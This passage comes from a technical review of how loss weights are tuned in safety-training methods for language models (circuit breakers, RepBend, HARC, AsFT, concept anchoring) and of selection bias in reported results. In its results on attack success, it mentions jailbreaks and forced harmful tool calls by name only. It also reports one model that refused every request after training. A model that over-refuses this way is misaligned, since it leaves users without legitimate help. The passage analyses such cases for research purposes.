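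The shape of the loss makes this unsurprising. The second term has no lower limit, because the loss keeps falling as unsafe representations move further away. Suppose that moving them by a distance $d$ also moves safe representations by $kd$. The first two terms then add up to

$$\left(\frac{k}{2} - \alpha\right) d$$

If $\alpha$ is below $k/2$, the best choice is not to move at all. If it is above $k/2$, these terms reward moving without limit. Something else has to stop the push, and the KL penalty can do so because it grows roughly with the square of a small change. If it equals $q d^2$, the best distance is

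$$d = \frac{\alpha - k/2}{2\gamma q}$$

With $k = 0.8$, a weight of 0.3 gives no push, and a weight of 0.7 gives three times the push of 0.5, even though these are neighboring values in the search. Real models are not this simple, but the example shows how a modest change in one weight could take the method from ineffective to destructive. Stopping early also limits the push, which is why the number of training steps matters so much for this kind of loss.

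In its own evaluation, RepBend with the chosen settings cut the average success rate across eight kinds of attack from 60.6% to 3.2% for Mistral-7B and from 34.0% to 3.1% for Llama-3-8B. General ability fell by less than two points for both models. The models also complied with harmless but suspicious-looking requests from XSTest, a standard test of excessive refusal, almost as often as before.

### The same methods on other models

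Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, trained circuit breakers and RepBend on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B as baselines for their own method. The table gives each model's average attack success rate over four kinds of attack and the share of harmless XSTest requests it refused.

| Method | Llama: attacks | Llama: refusals | Qwen: attacks | Qwen: refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 10.9% | 63.2% | 9.1% |
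| Circuit breakers | 12.0% | 11.3% | 50.9% | 5.7% |
| RepBend | 7.8% | 87.8% | 1.9% | 100% |
| HARC | 9.2% | 3.5% | 13.3% | 2.6% |

Circuit breakers cut successful attacks by nearly three-quarters on Llama but by only a fifth on Qwen. On Qwen, they did not reduce the success rate of DeepInception, an attack that hides a request inside nested fictional scenes. The rate was 63.7% before training and 64.7% after.

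The training may have been too weak for Qwen. The model refused fewer harmless requests than before and lost little general ability, so it seems it could have tolerated stronger training. The results could also reflect a real difference in how well the method suits the two models. Testing a range of learning rates, training lengths and layers on Qwen would help distinguish these explanations.

RepBend failed in the opposite way on Qwen, where the trained model blocked almost every attack by refusing everything. The model's MT-Bench score fell from 0.824 to 0.100 on a scale of 0 to 1. Its MMLU score barely changed, from 76.4% to 76.3%, because a multiple-choice test can be scored without the model writing an answer. Someone choosing loss weights by attack success and MMLU alone would have rated this useless model highly.

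For Qwen-2.5-14B, Yousefpour and colleagues kept the loss weights and target layers from their earlier experiments and adjusted only the learning rate and the number of steps. The success rate of HarmBench attacks fell from 17.2% to 7.5%, while compliance with harmless XSTest requests fell only from 86.7% to 82.2%. On the much smaller Gemma-2-2B, the same weights reduced compliance more. The success rate of HarmBench attacks fell from 11.6% to 6.6%, but compliance with a second set of harmless requests fell from 98.8% to 82.8%.

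The two evaluations of RepBend used different model sizes and may have used different training data, so something other than the loss weights could explain why their results disagree. The success on Qwen-2.5-14B is also weaker evidence that the weights transfer between models than it first appears. When a loss term has no lower limit, the learning rate and number of steps control how far training pushes the representations, so tuning them can compensate for a poor weight.

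### Settings and loss shapes that held up

The most stable designs measure the change in a model's representations as an angle and stop rewarding further change at a set point. Zou and colleagues used the same two layers, 150 steps and schedule for Mistral and Llama, and changed only $\alpha$, which does not alter the balance. They then kept the Llama settings for a function-calling model and added examples of harmful tool use to the training data. When an attacker forced the model to begin a harmful call, the rate at which it completed the call fell from 82% to 14%. Its score on an ordinary function-calling test rose from 74.8 to 76.0. The weak result on Qwen shows that an angle-based loss can fail, but it did not damage that model.

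HARC also uses angles with a stopping point. Chua and colleagues find one direction in the representations that indicates harmful content and another that indicates refusal. For a harmful prompt, the loss is

$$\max(0,\ m - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\ m - p_{\text{ref}})$$

where each $p$ is the cosine between the model's representation and one of the directions, and $m$ is the required margin. Once both cosines exceed $m$, the loss is zero and training stops pushing. A similar term acts on the model's response, in case it recognizes the harm only after it has begun to answer. The full loss adds a KL penalty on harmless conversations and a cross-entropy term that teaches explicit refusals, so it still has four weights. Chua and colleagues gave the KL penalty the largest one, because general ability was the easiest property to damage.

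They also replaced the manual search for a layer with a formula. Let $v_h$ and $v_r$ be the harmfulness and refusal directions in the prompt, and $v_h'$ and $v_r'$ the same directions in the response. Each layer gets the score

$$(1 - |\cos(v_h, v_r)|)\,(1 - |\cos(v_h', v_r')|)\;|\cos(v_h, v_h')|\;|\cos(v_r, v_r')|$$

The score is high where the model keeps harmfulness and refusal separate but represents each in the same way in the prompt and the response. The formula selected layers 25 to 28 in Llama and 21 to 24 in Qwen, about three-quarters of the way through each model. It needed no adjustment for any of the five model families tested. In a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, the scores followed nearly the same curve when plotted against relative depth. Because every factor is a cosine, the score does not depend on the length of the representations, which made RMU's layer so difficult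 to choose.

HARC has the best overall balance in the table above, but Chua and colleagues designed it and ran the competing methods only as baselines. They varied some of its loss weights but not the strength of the KL penalty, the learning rate or the size of the added parameter set, so the width of its usable range is uncertain. Combining HARC with direct preference optimization lowered the average attack success rate on Llama from 9.2% to 1.5% but raised it on Qwen from 13.3% to 26.0%.

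## When do sparsity and orthogonality penalties help, and when do they conflict?

Sparsity penalties simplify a model's internal structure by keeping few parts active, and orthogonality penalties do so by putting different concepts on separate directions. Developers can often impose such a structure exactly instead of penalizing departures from it. This removes a loss weight, but they still have to choose how many parts to keep or which directions to separate. Penalties can conflict with each other as well as with the main objective, especially if two of them act on the same property of a representation.

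### How an L1 penalty shrinks the features it keeps

The most common sparsity penalty is the L1 penalty, the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. Its effect is clearest for a single feature. Suppose that a value of $x > 0$ would give the best reconstruction, and training chooses $z \geq 0$ to minimize

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(z-x)^2 + w z$$

The derivative is $z - x + w$, which is zero at $z = x - w$. If $x$ is smaller than $w$, the derivative is positive for every allowed $z$, so the minimum is at $z = 0$. The solution is therefore

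$$z = \max(x - w,\ 0)$$

With a weight of 0.5, a feature of size 3 shrinks to 2.5 and one of size 0.4 becomes 0. (If the code omits the factor of ½, the penalty subtracts only $w/2$, so the same weight is half as strong.)

The sparsity penalty has the same slope at every positive value, so it subtracts the same amount from every feature that stays active. Its weight therefore controls both which features are set to zero and how much the others shrink.

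| Best value | L1, weight 0.5 | L1, weight 1.2 | Keep the 2 largest | Keep the largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 3 | 3 |
| 1.2 | 0.7 | 0 | 1.2 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

To remove the middle feature, a developer has to raise the weight to 1.2, which costs the largest feature 40% of its size.

A sparse autoencoder gives each feature a direction. It rebuilds a representation by multiplying each direction by its feature's activation and adding the results. If the directions have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, the formula above applies to each feature separately. In real autoencoders the directions overlap, but the L1 penalty still favors activations that are too small. A researcher who monitors a model through these features would underestimate the strong ones and might miss a weak one, such as a faint sign of deception.

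Training can also lower the penalty without making the activations sparser. If the directions can grow longer, halving every activation and doubling the length of every direction halves the penalty but leaves the reconstruction unchanged. Developers can prevent this by fixing the lengths or including them in the penalty.

A top-k rule avoids the shrinkage by keeping the $k$ largest activations and setting the rest to zero, with no penalty in the loss. The number $k$ sets the sparsity level directly, regardless of scale. If all three features in the table double in size, an L1 weight of 0.5 leaves three active instead of two, whereas a top-k rule with $k = 2$ still keeps two. Developers can also search for the L1 weight that gives a chosen level, such as 50% sparsity, but that does not undo the shrinkage.

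The top-$k$ rule also has drawbacks. It uses the same number of features for simple and complicated inputs, and a feature outside the top $k$ for an input gets no gradient from that input, so some features may never become useful.

### Language models with few nonzero weights

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) applied a similar rule to a language model's parameters. They trained small models on Python code and, after each optimizer step, set all but the largest entries of every weight matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about 1 parameter in 1,000 is nonzero. They also kept only the largest quarter of the activations at many points in the network.

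Gao and colleagues wanted to make the models' computations simple enough for people to follow. They wrote 20 small tasks, such as deciding whether a string should close with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit, or set of connected components, that could still do the task with every other component held at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same loss on its training text. The circuit for quotation marks had 12 components and 9 connections.

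One circuit was clear enough to reveal a flaw. The model tracked how deeply lists were nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. The researchers predicted that a long list would dilute this average and cause errors, and it did. Dense models of similar ability had the same flaw. In follow-up work, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero parameters in weight-sparse models can each be explained separately, which was not true of dense models.

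Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of comparable ability, so the method is impractical for leading models. At a fixed model size, fewer nonzero weights made circuits simpler but the model less capable. Making the model wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights constant improved both simplicity and capability.

Even with the sparsity level fixed, Gao and colleagues had to tune other settings. They started with a dense model and gradually removed weights over the first half of training. This helped only if they raised the learning rate in proportion to $1/\sqrt{L_0}$, where $L_0$ is the number of nonzero weights. When 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero, this multiplies the learning rate by about 32. They also kept at least four nonzero weights for each neuron so that fewer neurons stopped working altogether.

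Their search for circuits did use a weighted penalty on circuit size, but they then adjusted each circuit's size until its task loss met a stated limit, usually 0.15. This made the comparison between sparse and dense models fairer, because circuits from both had to perform equally well whatever the penalty's weight.

### Orthogonality penalties and projection

For two vectors $u$ and $v$ at an angle $\theta$, a standard orthogonality penalty is the squared cosine

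$$R(u, v) = \frac{(u \cdot v)^2}{\lVert u \rVert^2\, \lVert v \rVert^2} = \cos^2\theta$$

The squared cosine penalty on two vectors at angle $\theta$ is 0 when they are orthogonal and 1 when they are parallel. Its derivative with respect to $\theta$ is $-\sin 2\theta$, so the push toward a right angle is strongest at 45° and falls to zero at 0° and 90°. Two nearly parallel vectors therefore separate slowly at first, and two nearly orthogonal ones can keep a small overlap if that lowers the main loss.

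The squared cosine penalty can also fall while the model moves just as far along a protected direction. Suppose the protected direction is $v = (1, 0)$ and the change to the model is $u = (1, 1)$, which gives a penalty of 0.5. Changing $u$ to $(1, 3)$ lowers the penalty to 0.1, but the model still moves by 1 along $v$.

Penalizing the squared component along $v$ closes this loophole. If the main loss is quadratic, as in the earlier one-parameter example, a weight of 10 still permits 9% of the original movement. Projection subtracts the whole component along $v$. It has no loss weight, but it protects only the direction the developer chose. If that direction is 30° away from the true one, projection still leaves a quarter ($\sin^2 30°$) of any movement along the true direction. Gradient projection and Safe LoRA, described earlier, depend on such a choice.

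### A penalty on movement off a safety direction

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AsFT*, turned the idea behind Safe LoRA into a penalty. They subtract a base model's parameters from those of its safety-trained version and call the result the alignment direction. During fine-tuning, they split the change in parameters $\Delta W$ into a part along this direction and a part $\Delta W_\perp$ at right angles to it, and penalize the second:

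$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda \lVert \Delta W_\perp \rVert^2$$

In their main test, they trained Llama-2-7B to classify news articles, using 1,000 examples, 10% of them harmful. Raising the weight from 0 to 1 cut the share of harmful answers from 17.6% to 4.0% and left accuracy at 84.3%. They report that any weight from 0.1 to 10 worked well on this dataset and others, but that accuracy fell at weights above 10. This hundredfold range is much wider than the range that worked for the KL penalties in the earlier experiments.

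A weight of 1 also reduced harmful answers in three other models. Each cell gives the share of harmful answers and then task accuracy.

| Model | No defense | Safe LoRA (projection) | AsFT (penalty) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 17.6% / 84.3% | 5.6% / 81.2% | 4.0% / 84.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | 73.6% / 90.3% | 26.4% / 87.8% | 15.2% / 92.3% |
| Qwen-2-7B | 49.2% / 90.3% | 8.4% / 85.5% | 5.2% / 87.9% |
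| Gemma-2-9B | 32.0% / 88.3% | 8.4% / 84.7% | 6.0% / 86.6% |

The penalty beat the projection on both measures for every model. Yang and colleagues think this is probably because Safe LoRA's discrete projections disrupt the consistency of learned features across layers. Timing may matter too, because Safe LoRA projects the parameters after fine-tuning, while a penalty acts throughout training and lets the layers adapt together. A projection applied at every step might share this advantage, so the comparison does not show that penalties are better in general.

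It is less clear that the alignment direction explains the result. Yang and colleagues could move Llama-2 13 times farther along the alignment direction than along a harmful one before it became unsafe, Qwen-2 44 times farther and Gemma-2 67 times farther. They also found that harmful updates are nearly orthogonal to the alignment direction, with an average cosine of 0.0006. But random directions were nearly orthogonal to it too, with a cosine of 0.0085, and models stay safe when they move a moderate distance along them. Orthogonality to the alignment direction is therefore not enough to make a change harmful.

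These cosines also suggest that the penalty applies to nearly all of any update. The squared cosine is the share of an update's squared length that lies along the alignment direction, about 0.00004% for the harmful updates and 0.007% for the random ones. The penalty may therefore work mainly by limiting how far the parameters move in any direction. Yang and colleagues also tested the reverse penalty, on movement along the alignment direction, and harmful answers stayed frequent at every penalty weight they tested. That would also happen if the reverse penalty left almost the whole update unrestricted. A plain penalty on the size of the update would be a more informative comparison. The closest baseline, Lisa, limits drift from an earlier model and left 16.8% of answers harmful, but it differs from AsFT in other ways too.

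The choice of direction affects the results. For cases where no base model is available, Yang and colleagues estimated a harmful direction from harmful examples and steered training away from it. Across five dataset sizes, an average of 9.0% of answers were harmful with this method, compared with 3.2% with the alignment direction and 14.8% with no defense. Lu and colleagues argue that large models are redundant enough that harmful training can get around restrictions on their internal changes. Methods that protect a few directions are particularly vulnerable to this, whether they use a penalty or a projection.

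### Two penalties that pulled against each other

Sandy Fraser, an independent researcher, encountered a conflict between auxiliary loss terms while training small networks on colors. *Selective regularization for alignment-focused representation engineering* describes an autoencoder that encodes a color's red, green and blue values as a four-dimensional representation, then reconstructs the color. Auxiliary loss terms place a chosen concept at a known location in that representation during training, so that developers can later find it without a search. Red stands in for a concept such as deception.

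Fraser wanted every representation $z$ to have length 1, so that only its direction would carry meaning, and added the term

$$(\lVert z \rVert - 1)^2$$

At the start of training, all the representations lie close to the origin. The easiest way to lower this term is to move the whole cluster to one small patch of the sphere of radius 1. Fraser therefore added a repulsion term that grows as two points get closer, with their squared distance in the denominator:

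$$\frac{1}{\lVert z_i - z_j \rVert^2}$$

This repulsion acts along the straight line between two points on the sphere, so it pushes each point partly along the sphere, as intended, and partly outward. At distance $d$, the total push on each point has strength $2/d^3$, and the outward part has strength $1/d^2$. The unit-length term pulls the points back toward the sphere.

The outward push never disappears. Suppose two points sit on opposite sides of the origin, as far apart as the sphere allows, at a distance $r$ from the center. With equal weights, the total loss is

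$$2(r-1)^2 + \frac{1}{4r^2}$$

This loss is smallest at $r \approx 1.10$, so the points settle outside the sphere. Multiplying the repulsion weight by ten moves them out to 1.43. No choice of weights satisfies both terms, because each changes the length of the representation.

In Fraser's runs, the combined loss was about 1 without repulsion and reached nearly 10,000 with it, even with only six colors. The conflict may not explain all of this increase, because the repulsion term has no upper limit and a single pair of points 0.01 apart would contribute 10,000.

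### Why repulsion by angle removed the conflict

Fraser then replaced distance with angle, using the tenth power of the cosine between two representations. With an exponent of 2, this would be the squared-cosine penalty defined above. The higher exponent concentrates the penalty on nearly parallel pairs, and it falls to half its maximum at 21°. Because the exponent is even, the penalty also discourages exactly opposite directions.

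Multiplying $z$ by a positive number does not change its angle to any other vector. The gradient of the angular term therefore has no component along $z$. The gradient of the unit-length term is

$$2\,(\lVert z \rVert - 1)\,\frac{z}{\lVert z \rVert}$$

which points entirely along $z$. The two gradients are at right angles, so a small step that lowers one term leaves the other unchanged. The angular term also cannot exceed 1 for any pair, which prevents a few close points from dominating the loss. After the change, Fraser could leave the repulsion on throughout training. The circuit-breaker loss described earlier likewise measures change by angle.

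The argument holds exactly only for the representations themselves. The model computes every color's representation with the same parameters, so an update that rotates one representation can still change the length of another. Designing loss terms to act on different properties therefore reduces conflict but does not rule it out.

*Experiment 1.8*, a notebook from the same project, trained with all 31 combinations of five auxiliary terms to test what each term contributed. The points bunched up on one side of the sphere without repulsion, and in the middle without a unit-length term. Removing the term that anchored red left red in the wrong place, and removing the one that confined vivid colors to a plane let them spread into other dimensions. Two of the five terms encouraged unit length, one for all colors and one for vivid colors only, and the notebook does not establish whether both were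 needed. These judgments all rest on plots of a single seed.

### Weights that change during training

*Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations* (Fraser and Wielopolski, 2025) removed the unit-length term. The network divides each representation by its length, so the length is always 1 and needs no loss weight. Fraser had earlier preferred a penalty because, without one, the vectors before normalization might be so close to the origin that a small disturbance would reverse their direction.

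An anchor term pulls examples labeled "red" toward the first axis. Only about 83 of the 96,064 training samples had this label. One intervention, suppression, subtracts the part of a representation that lies along the red direction whenever the model runs. The other, permanent removal, sets all the weights connected to the first axis to zero. The table shows how much each raised the reconstruction error.

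| Auxiliary terms | Intervention | Red | Cyan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor | Suppression | +0.28 | 0 |
| Anchor | Removal | +0.33 | +0.34 |
| Anchor and repulsion from the axis | Suppression | +0.21 | 0 |
| Anchor and repulsion from the axis | Removal | +0.34 | 0 |

With the anchor alone, removing red also destroyed cyan, its opposite, because cyan used the negative end of the same axis. To reserve the axis for red, Fraser and Wielopolski added a term that penalizes the square of every representation's first coordinate. For vectors of length 1, that square is the squared cosine of the angle to the red axis, so the term is an orthogonality penalty. A second term pushes representations away from the negative end of the axis.

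The orthogonality penalty applies to all colors, including red, so it directly opposes the anchor. Let $c$ be the cosine between a red example and the axis. The two terms add up to

$$w_a (1 - c) + w_s c^2$$

where $w_a$ is the anchor weight and $w_s$ is the weight on the orthogonality penalty. The minimum is at $c = w_a / (2w_s)$, up to a maximum of 1. With equal weights, red would settle 60° away from its intended direction. It reaches the axis only if the anchor weight is at least twice the other, but a weak orthogonality penalty may not clear the axis of other colors.

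The researchers got around this by changing the weights over the 1,500 training steps. The orthogonality penalty was strong at first, to clear the axis. The anchor became dominant around step 200, and by step 750 the orthogonality penalty had fallen almost to zero. They report that every experiment needed such a schedule and that they found no good fixed weights. In an earlier test, Fraser found that smooth and abrupt schedules produced almost the same final structure, so the order of the phases seems to matter more than the exact shape of the weight curves.

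A schedule replaces each weight with several settings. The schedule for the three terms that controlled red in the second model had ten pairs of a step and a weight. The researchers chose these pairs by watching how the representations moved during training, which worked because a person can see whether four or five dimensions of color look right. A language model's representations have thousands of dimensions, so its developers would need another way to decide when to change a weight.

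The more complicated loss also gave less consistent results. Fraser and Wielopolski trained 60 networks with different seeds for each experiment and measured how well a color's similarity to red predicted the damage to it. The average $R^2$ was 0.95 (standard deviation 0.02) for suppression with the simpler loss and 0.86 (standard deviation 0.15) for permanent removal with the added repulsion. The networks in the table are the most selective ones on the trade-off curve from each set of 60, with $R^2$ values of 0.99 and 0.98, so a typical run would have a lower $R^2$. Part of the gap between the two experiments may come from the different shapes of their networks.

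Fraser and Wielopolski, who published the work at an ICLR 2026 workshop, acknowledge that it is far from a language model. Colors have three dimensions and an obvious measure of similarity, and a computer can label them automatically, whereas concepts such as deception depend on context and people disagree about examples. A transformer also has connections that carry information around its layers, so it might represent an anchored concept somewhere else as well. Anchoring many concepts would add more terms that attract and repel, which the researchers expect could eventually make training difficult or reduce performance on the main task.

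## Does tuning the loss weights overfit the reported results?

Many of the results above come from sweeps over loss weights, after which researchers report the setting that worked best. The published score can be better than another developer would get with the same method. The researchers may have chosen the weight on the same test prompts that produced the score, tuned their own method more carefully than its competitors, or tuned it against a test that was too easy. Choosing on the test data inflated scores only modestly in the one large experiment that measured this effect, but correcting for unequal tuning and weak tests has overturned whole conclusions.

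### Picking the best of several noisy scores

Suppose a developer tries 20 loss weights that are all equally good. With each of them the model fails on 10% of harmful requests, and the developer tests each on its own random sample of 100 requests. The standard error of each measured failure rate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{100}} = 0.03$$

or 3 percentage points. The lowest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations below the mean, so the best weight will appear to fail about $10 - 1.87 \times 3 = 4.4$% of the time. The developer would report that tuning had more than halved the failures, when it had changed nothing. Statisticians call this selection bias.

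The normal distribution is an approximation, and an exact binomial calculation gives 4.8%. The table shows the exact average for other sweeps, again with a true failure rate of 10% for every setting.

| Settings tried | 100 prompts each | 1,000 prompts each |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6.6% | 8.9% |
| 20 | 4.8% | 8.3% |
| 100 | 3.3% | 7.7% |

Researchers normally test every setting on the same prompts, which makes the bias smaller. Some requests are harder to refuse than others, so models from one sweep tend to fail on the same ones, and their measured failure rates rise and fall together. If the correlation between these rates is $\rho$, the bias is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. At a correlation of 0.75 it halves, and the best of the 20 settings appears to fail about 7.2% of the time. The error shared by all settings still affects the reported number, but it is as likely to make the method look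 worse as better.

Other choices increase the bias. Trying five values of the weight, four layers and five saved checkpoints gives 100 candidates, and trying schedules that change the weight during training adds more. Checkpoints from one run resemble each other, so they add less bias than separate runs would. Informal choices, such as dropping a loss term after seeing a disappointing score, also add bias.

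The calculation also leaves out chance variation between training runs. If changing the seed alone produces a standard deviation of 3 points, the total standard deviation is $\sqrt{3^2 + 3^2} \approx 4.2$ points, and the best of 20 settings appears to fail only about 2% of the time. Using more prompts does not reduce the variation between runs, which can be large, as Fraser and colleagues found when they changed only the seed.

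A lucky seed produces a model that really is safer and will remain so on new prompts, whereas a lucky sample of prompts only makes a model look safer. But the advantage from a lucky seed disappears when someone else trains a model with the same loss weight and a different seed.

### How large the bias is in practice

Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, measured the effect directly with 36,000 training runs on two image tasks and three language tasks. For each of eight models per task, they drew 30 random settings, including the seed, and repeated this 30 times with new splits of the data. Each time, they compared the setting that did best on a separate validation set with the one that did best on the test set. The table gives the range across the eight models for three of the tasks.

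| Task | Gain from tuning on the test set | Standard deviation between runs | Repeats with no gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1D (simple signals) | 0.7 to 1.6 points | 1.8 to 2.5 points | 41% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 0.1 to 0.2 points | 0.2 to 0.3 points | 48% |
| MRPC (paraphrases) | 1.0 to 1.6 points | 1.2 to 1.4 points | 13% |

Tuning on the test set improved scores on every task, but mostly by less than the variation between runs. Often the same setting was best on both the test set and the separate tuning data, which left nothing to gain. The ranking of the models also barely changed, though two adjacent models that differed by 0.3 points swapped places on the paraphrase task. These results are reassuring only when researchers tune every method in the same way, because a method tuned on the test set still has an unfair advantage over one tuned on separate data.

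Nobody appears to have published the same experiment for safety training, so the size of the bias there is uncertain. It could be small, because a sweep over loss weights usually includes some that are plainly too weak or too strong, and the good ones may score best on any set of prompts. But safety tests can have as few as 100 prompts, and the bias was largest relative to noise on the language tasks, whose test sets were small. Fregonara and colleagues also warn that adjusting settings by hand in response to earlier scores could overfit more than the random search they used.

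Kim, Song and colleagues (2025) published their tuning results in *Defending MoE LLMs Against Harmful Fine-Tuning via Safety Routing Alignment*. The paper proposes SafeMoE, a method for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many subnetworks. SafeMoE's auxiliary term keeps the model's routing of harmful requests close to the reference model's. The researchers also tried three settings for each of three competing defenses. For each defense, they chose the least harmful setting that lowered the fine-tuning task score by no more than about one point. They measured harmfulness on the same 100 requests that they used for the main results.

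This choice slightly favors the competitors. Kim and colleagues chose the main parameter of their own method, SafeMoE, using only its task score, so tuning on the harmfulness test probably does not explain its lead. They also tested the models on a second set of harmful requests. SafeMoE still had the lowest rate of harmful answers for all three models in the main comparison, though for one of them its lead over the best competitor shrank from 11 points to about 3.

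The cutoff on task performance affected the comparison more. When Kim and colleagues trained a model called OLMoE to summarize dialogues, it scored 49.3 with no defense. A competing defense called Antidote gave these results:

| Antidote setting | Harmful answers | Task score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 45% | 49.3 |
| 0.03 (chosen) | 40% | 48.7 |
| 0.04 | 18% | 48.1 |

The strongest setting missed the cutoff by 0.2 points. A slightly looser cutoff would have more than halved Antidote's reported harmfulness, although SafeMoE would still have been ahead, with 5% harmful answers and a task score of 48.9. Publishing all three settings, rather than only the chosen one, lets readers see this.

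### When the new method gets more tuning than the old ones

In two other fields of machine learning, unequal tuning turned out to explain much of the apparent progress. One is metric learning, which trains a network to place similar images close together. Many papers reported relative improvements of more than 100% over the contrastive loss, a method from 2006. *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2020) found that most papers chose their settings using the test set and that many copied low scores for the old methods instead of running them properly. Some of those scores seem to come from an implementation that set one old method's margin to 1, when the best value is around 0.1.

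Musgrave and colleagues gave 14 methods the same network and 50 rounds of automatic tuning on separate data, then trained each ten times with its best settings. Methods from 2006 and 2019 performed similarly. On a dataset of bird photographs, the contrastive loss had the highest precision, at 68.1%. On cars it reached 81.8%, compared with 85.5% for the best newer method. The newer methods brought some improvement, but far less than their papers reported.

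Domain generalization aims to train models that work on unfamiliar kinds of data, such as sketches when the training images are photographs. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared eight specialized algorithms with ordinary training on seven datasets. They tried 20 random settings for each algorithm and repeated the study three times, including the search for settings, so that a lucky search would not decide the result. No algorithm beat ordinary training's average by more than one point.

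The data used for choosing settings also changed which algorithm looked best. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared an algorithm called invariant risk minimization with ordinary training on a dataset of colored digits. When they chose settings using data like the training data, invariant risk minimization scored 51.8% and ordinary training scored 52.0%. When they used data like the test data, the scores were 70.2% and 58.5%. A paper could therefore make the algorithm look useless or like a large advance by changing only this step. They conclude that an algorithm is incomplete until its designers specify how to choose its settings.

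Unlearning research shows that giving every method the same settings is also unfair. In *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied models that process both images and text, and found that five of eight earlier benchmarks had used one configuration for all methods. They then trained two methods at the same two learning rates. At 0.00001, RMU clearly won, and the other method, which uses a KL penalty on retained data, seemed to do nothing. At 0.00005, the KL method won by a wide margin. When they tuned each method separately, gradient difference, an old and simple method, ranked first of nine on one model and second on the other.

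A fair comparison gives each method a comparable opportunity to do well, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts it. One way is to give every method the same number of training runs. On one task, *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) allows nine runs per unlearning method, usually three learning rates combined with three values of one other setting. Gradient ascent has no other setting to tune, so it gets nine learning rates.

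A fixed budget puts methods with many loss weights at a disadvantage, because nine runs cannot cover them all. This disadvantage is reasonable if future users will have to retune the weights, and they often will. *UnlearningSoup* (2026) reports that unlearning settings tuned on one model or dataset frequently fail on others. A designer who thinks one set of weights works everywhere can fix them in advance and use the budget for other settings.

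### Comparing methods at the same level of ability

Even with equal tuning, one method can look safer than another simply because its designers chose a stronger weight. Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods*, address this by adjusting every unlearned model until it retains about the same share of its original ability. They mix its parameters $\theta$ with those of the reference model:

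$$\theta_{\text{mix}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{ref}} + \alpha\,\theta$$

For each method, they use the largest $\alpha$ that keeps performance on retained text above a fixed share of its original level. They then compare how much of the targeted text the mixed models can still reproduce. They measure this by extraction strength, which is high when a model can complete a text correctly from a short beginning.

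The table shows results for removing 10% of a set of facts about fictional authors from Llama-2-7B. NPO, a newer method, replaces the plain forget loss with one that weakens as the model forgets.

| Method | Retained text | Targeted text | Targeted text, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.31 |
| Gradient difference | 0.78 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Gradient ascent with a KL penalty | 0.78 | 0.28 | 0.12 |
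| NPO | 0.78 | 0.37 | 0.12 |
| RMU | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.32 |

With well-chosen retain weights, the two older methods matched or beat NPO. RMU may have done poorly because Wang and colleagues set its target length to only 2 at layer 21, where representations are probably much longer. The ranking also depended on the task. When they removed 5% of the facts instead of 10%, the KL method and NPO did better than gradient difference.

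Mixing parameters is a convenient way to match retained ability, but it can affect the ranking. One method's changes might survive mixing better than another's, even if a smaller loss weight would have served both equally well. Wang and colleagues decided against matching the models by tuning alone because small changes in settings often altered the results too abruptly. *Modeling LLM Unlearning as an Asymmetric Two-Task Learning Problem* (2026) instead tunes the forget and retain weights until the methods forget roughly equal amounts, then compares what they retain. If mixing and tuning produce different rankings, the ranking depends on how the models were matched.

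Studies of fine-tuning have a similar problem, because a safety score means little unless the model has also learned its task. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained four small models on harmless data, including four tasks with answers they could check. They compared ordinary fine-tuning with the projection method Safe LoRA. They had 20 checkpoints for each model and task, from four configurations and five passes through the data.

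Their results for an eight-billion-parameter Llama model trained on science questions show how much the selection rule matters.

| Method and selection rule | Task accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning, most accurate checkpoint | 74.1% | 3.6% |
| Safe LoRA, safest checkpoint | 67.7% | 3.3% |
| Safe LoRA, most accurate checkpoint | 69.9% | 6.7% |

Safe LoRA looks slightly safer than ordinary fine-tuning under one rule and nearly twice as harmful under the other. With 1,840 safety questions, the standard error is about half a percentage point, so noise in the questions could easily explain the gap between 3.3% and 3.6% but cannot explain the gap between the two Safe LoRA checkpoints.

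The conclusions also depended on the choice of questions and judge. After training on grade-school mathematics, the same Llama model was less harmful than the original on one set of requests and more harmful on another. For the smallest model, harmful answers often became rarer during training while compliance with unsafe requests rose. One judge measured harmfulness by checking for unsafe content, and another measured compliance by checking for refusals.

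Judges also made mistakes on incoherent answers. A four-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on multiple-choice questions began answering safety questions with a single letter, and the judge called many of these answers unsafe. The model's measured harmfulness rose from 27% to 49%. Safe LoRA lowered it to 4–6%, but some of that drop may come from more coherent answers. A developer who tuned a penalty against this judge might choose the weight that best preserved normal sentences and mistake it for the safest one. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend reporting a measure of coherence next to every safety score.

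A metric that combines safety and ability can also favor a kind of failure it does not measure. *OpenUnlearning* (2025) tuned methods on an average of how little the resulting models remembered and how useful they remained, leaving out measures of privacy. Gradient difference ranked first because it easily removes too much, which this average did not penalize.

### Tuning against a test that is too weak

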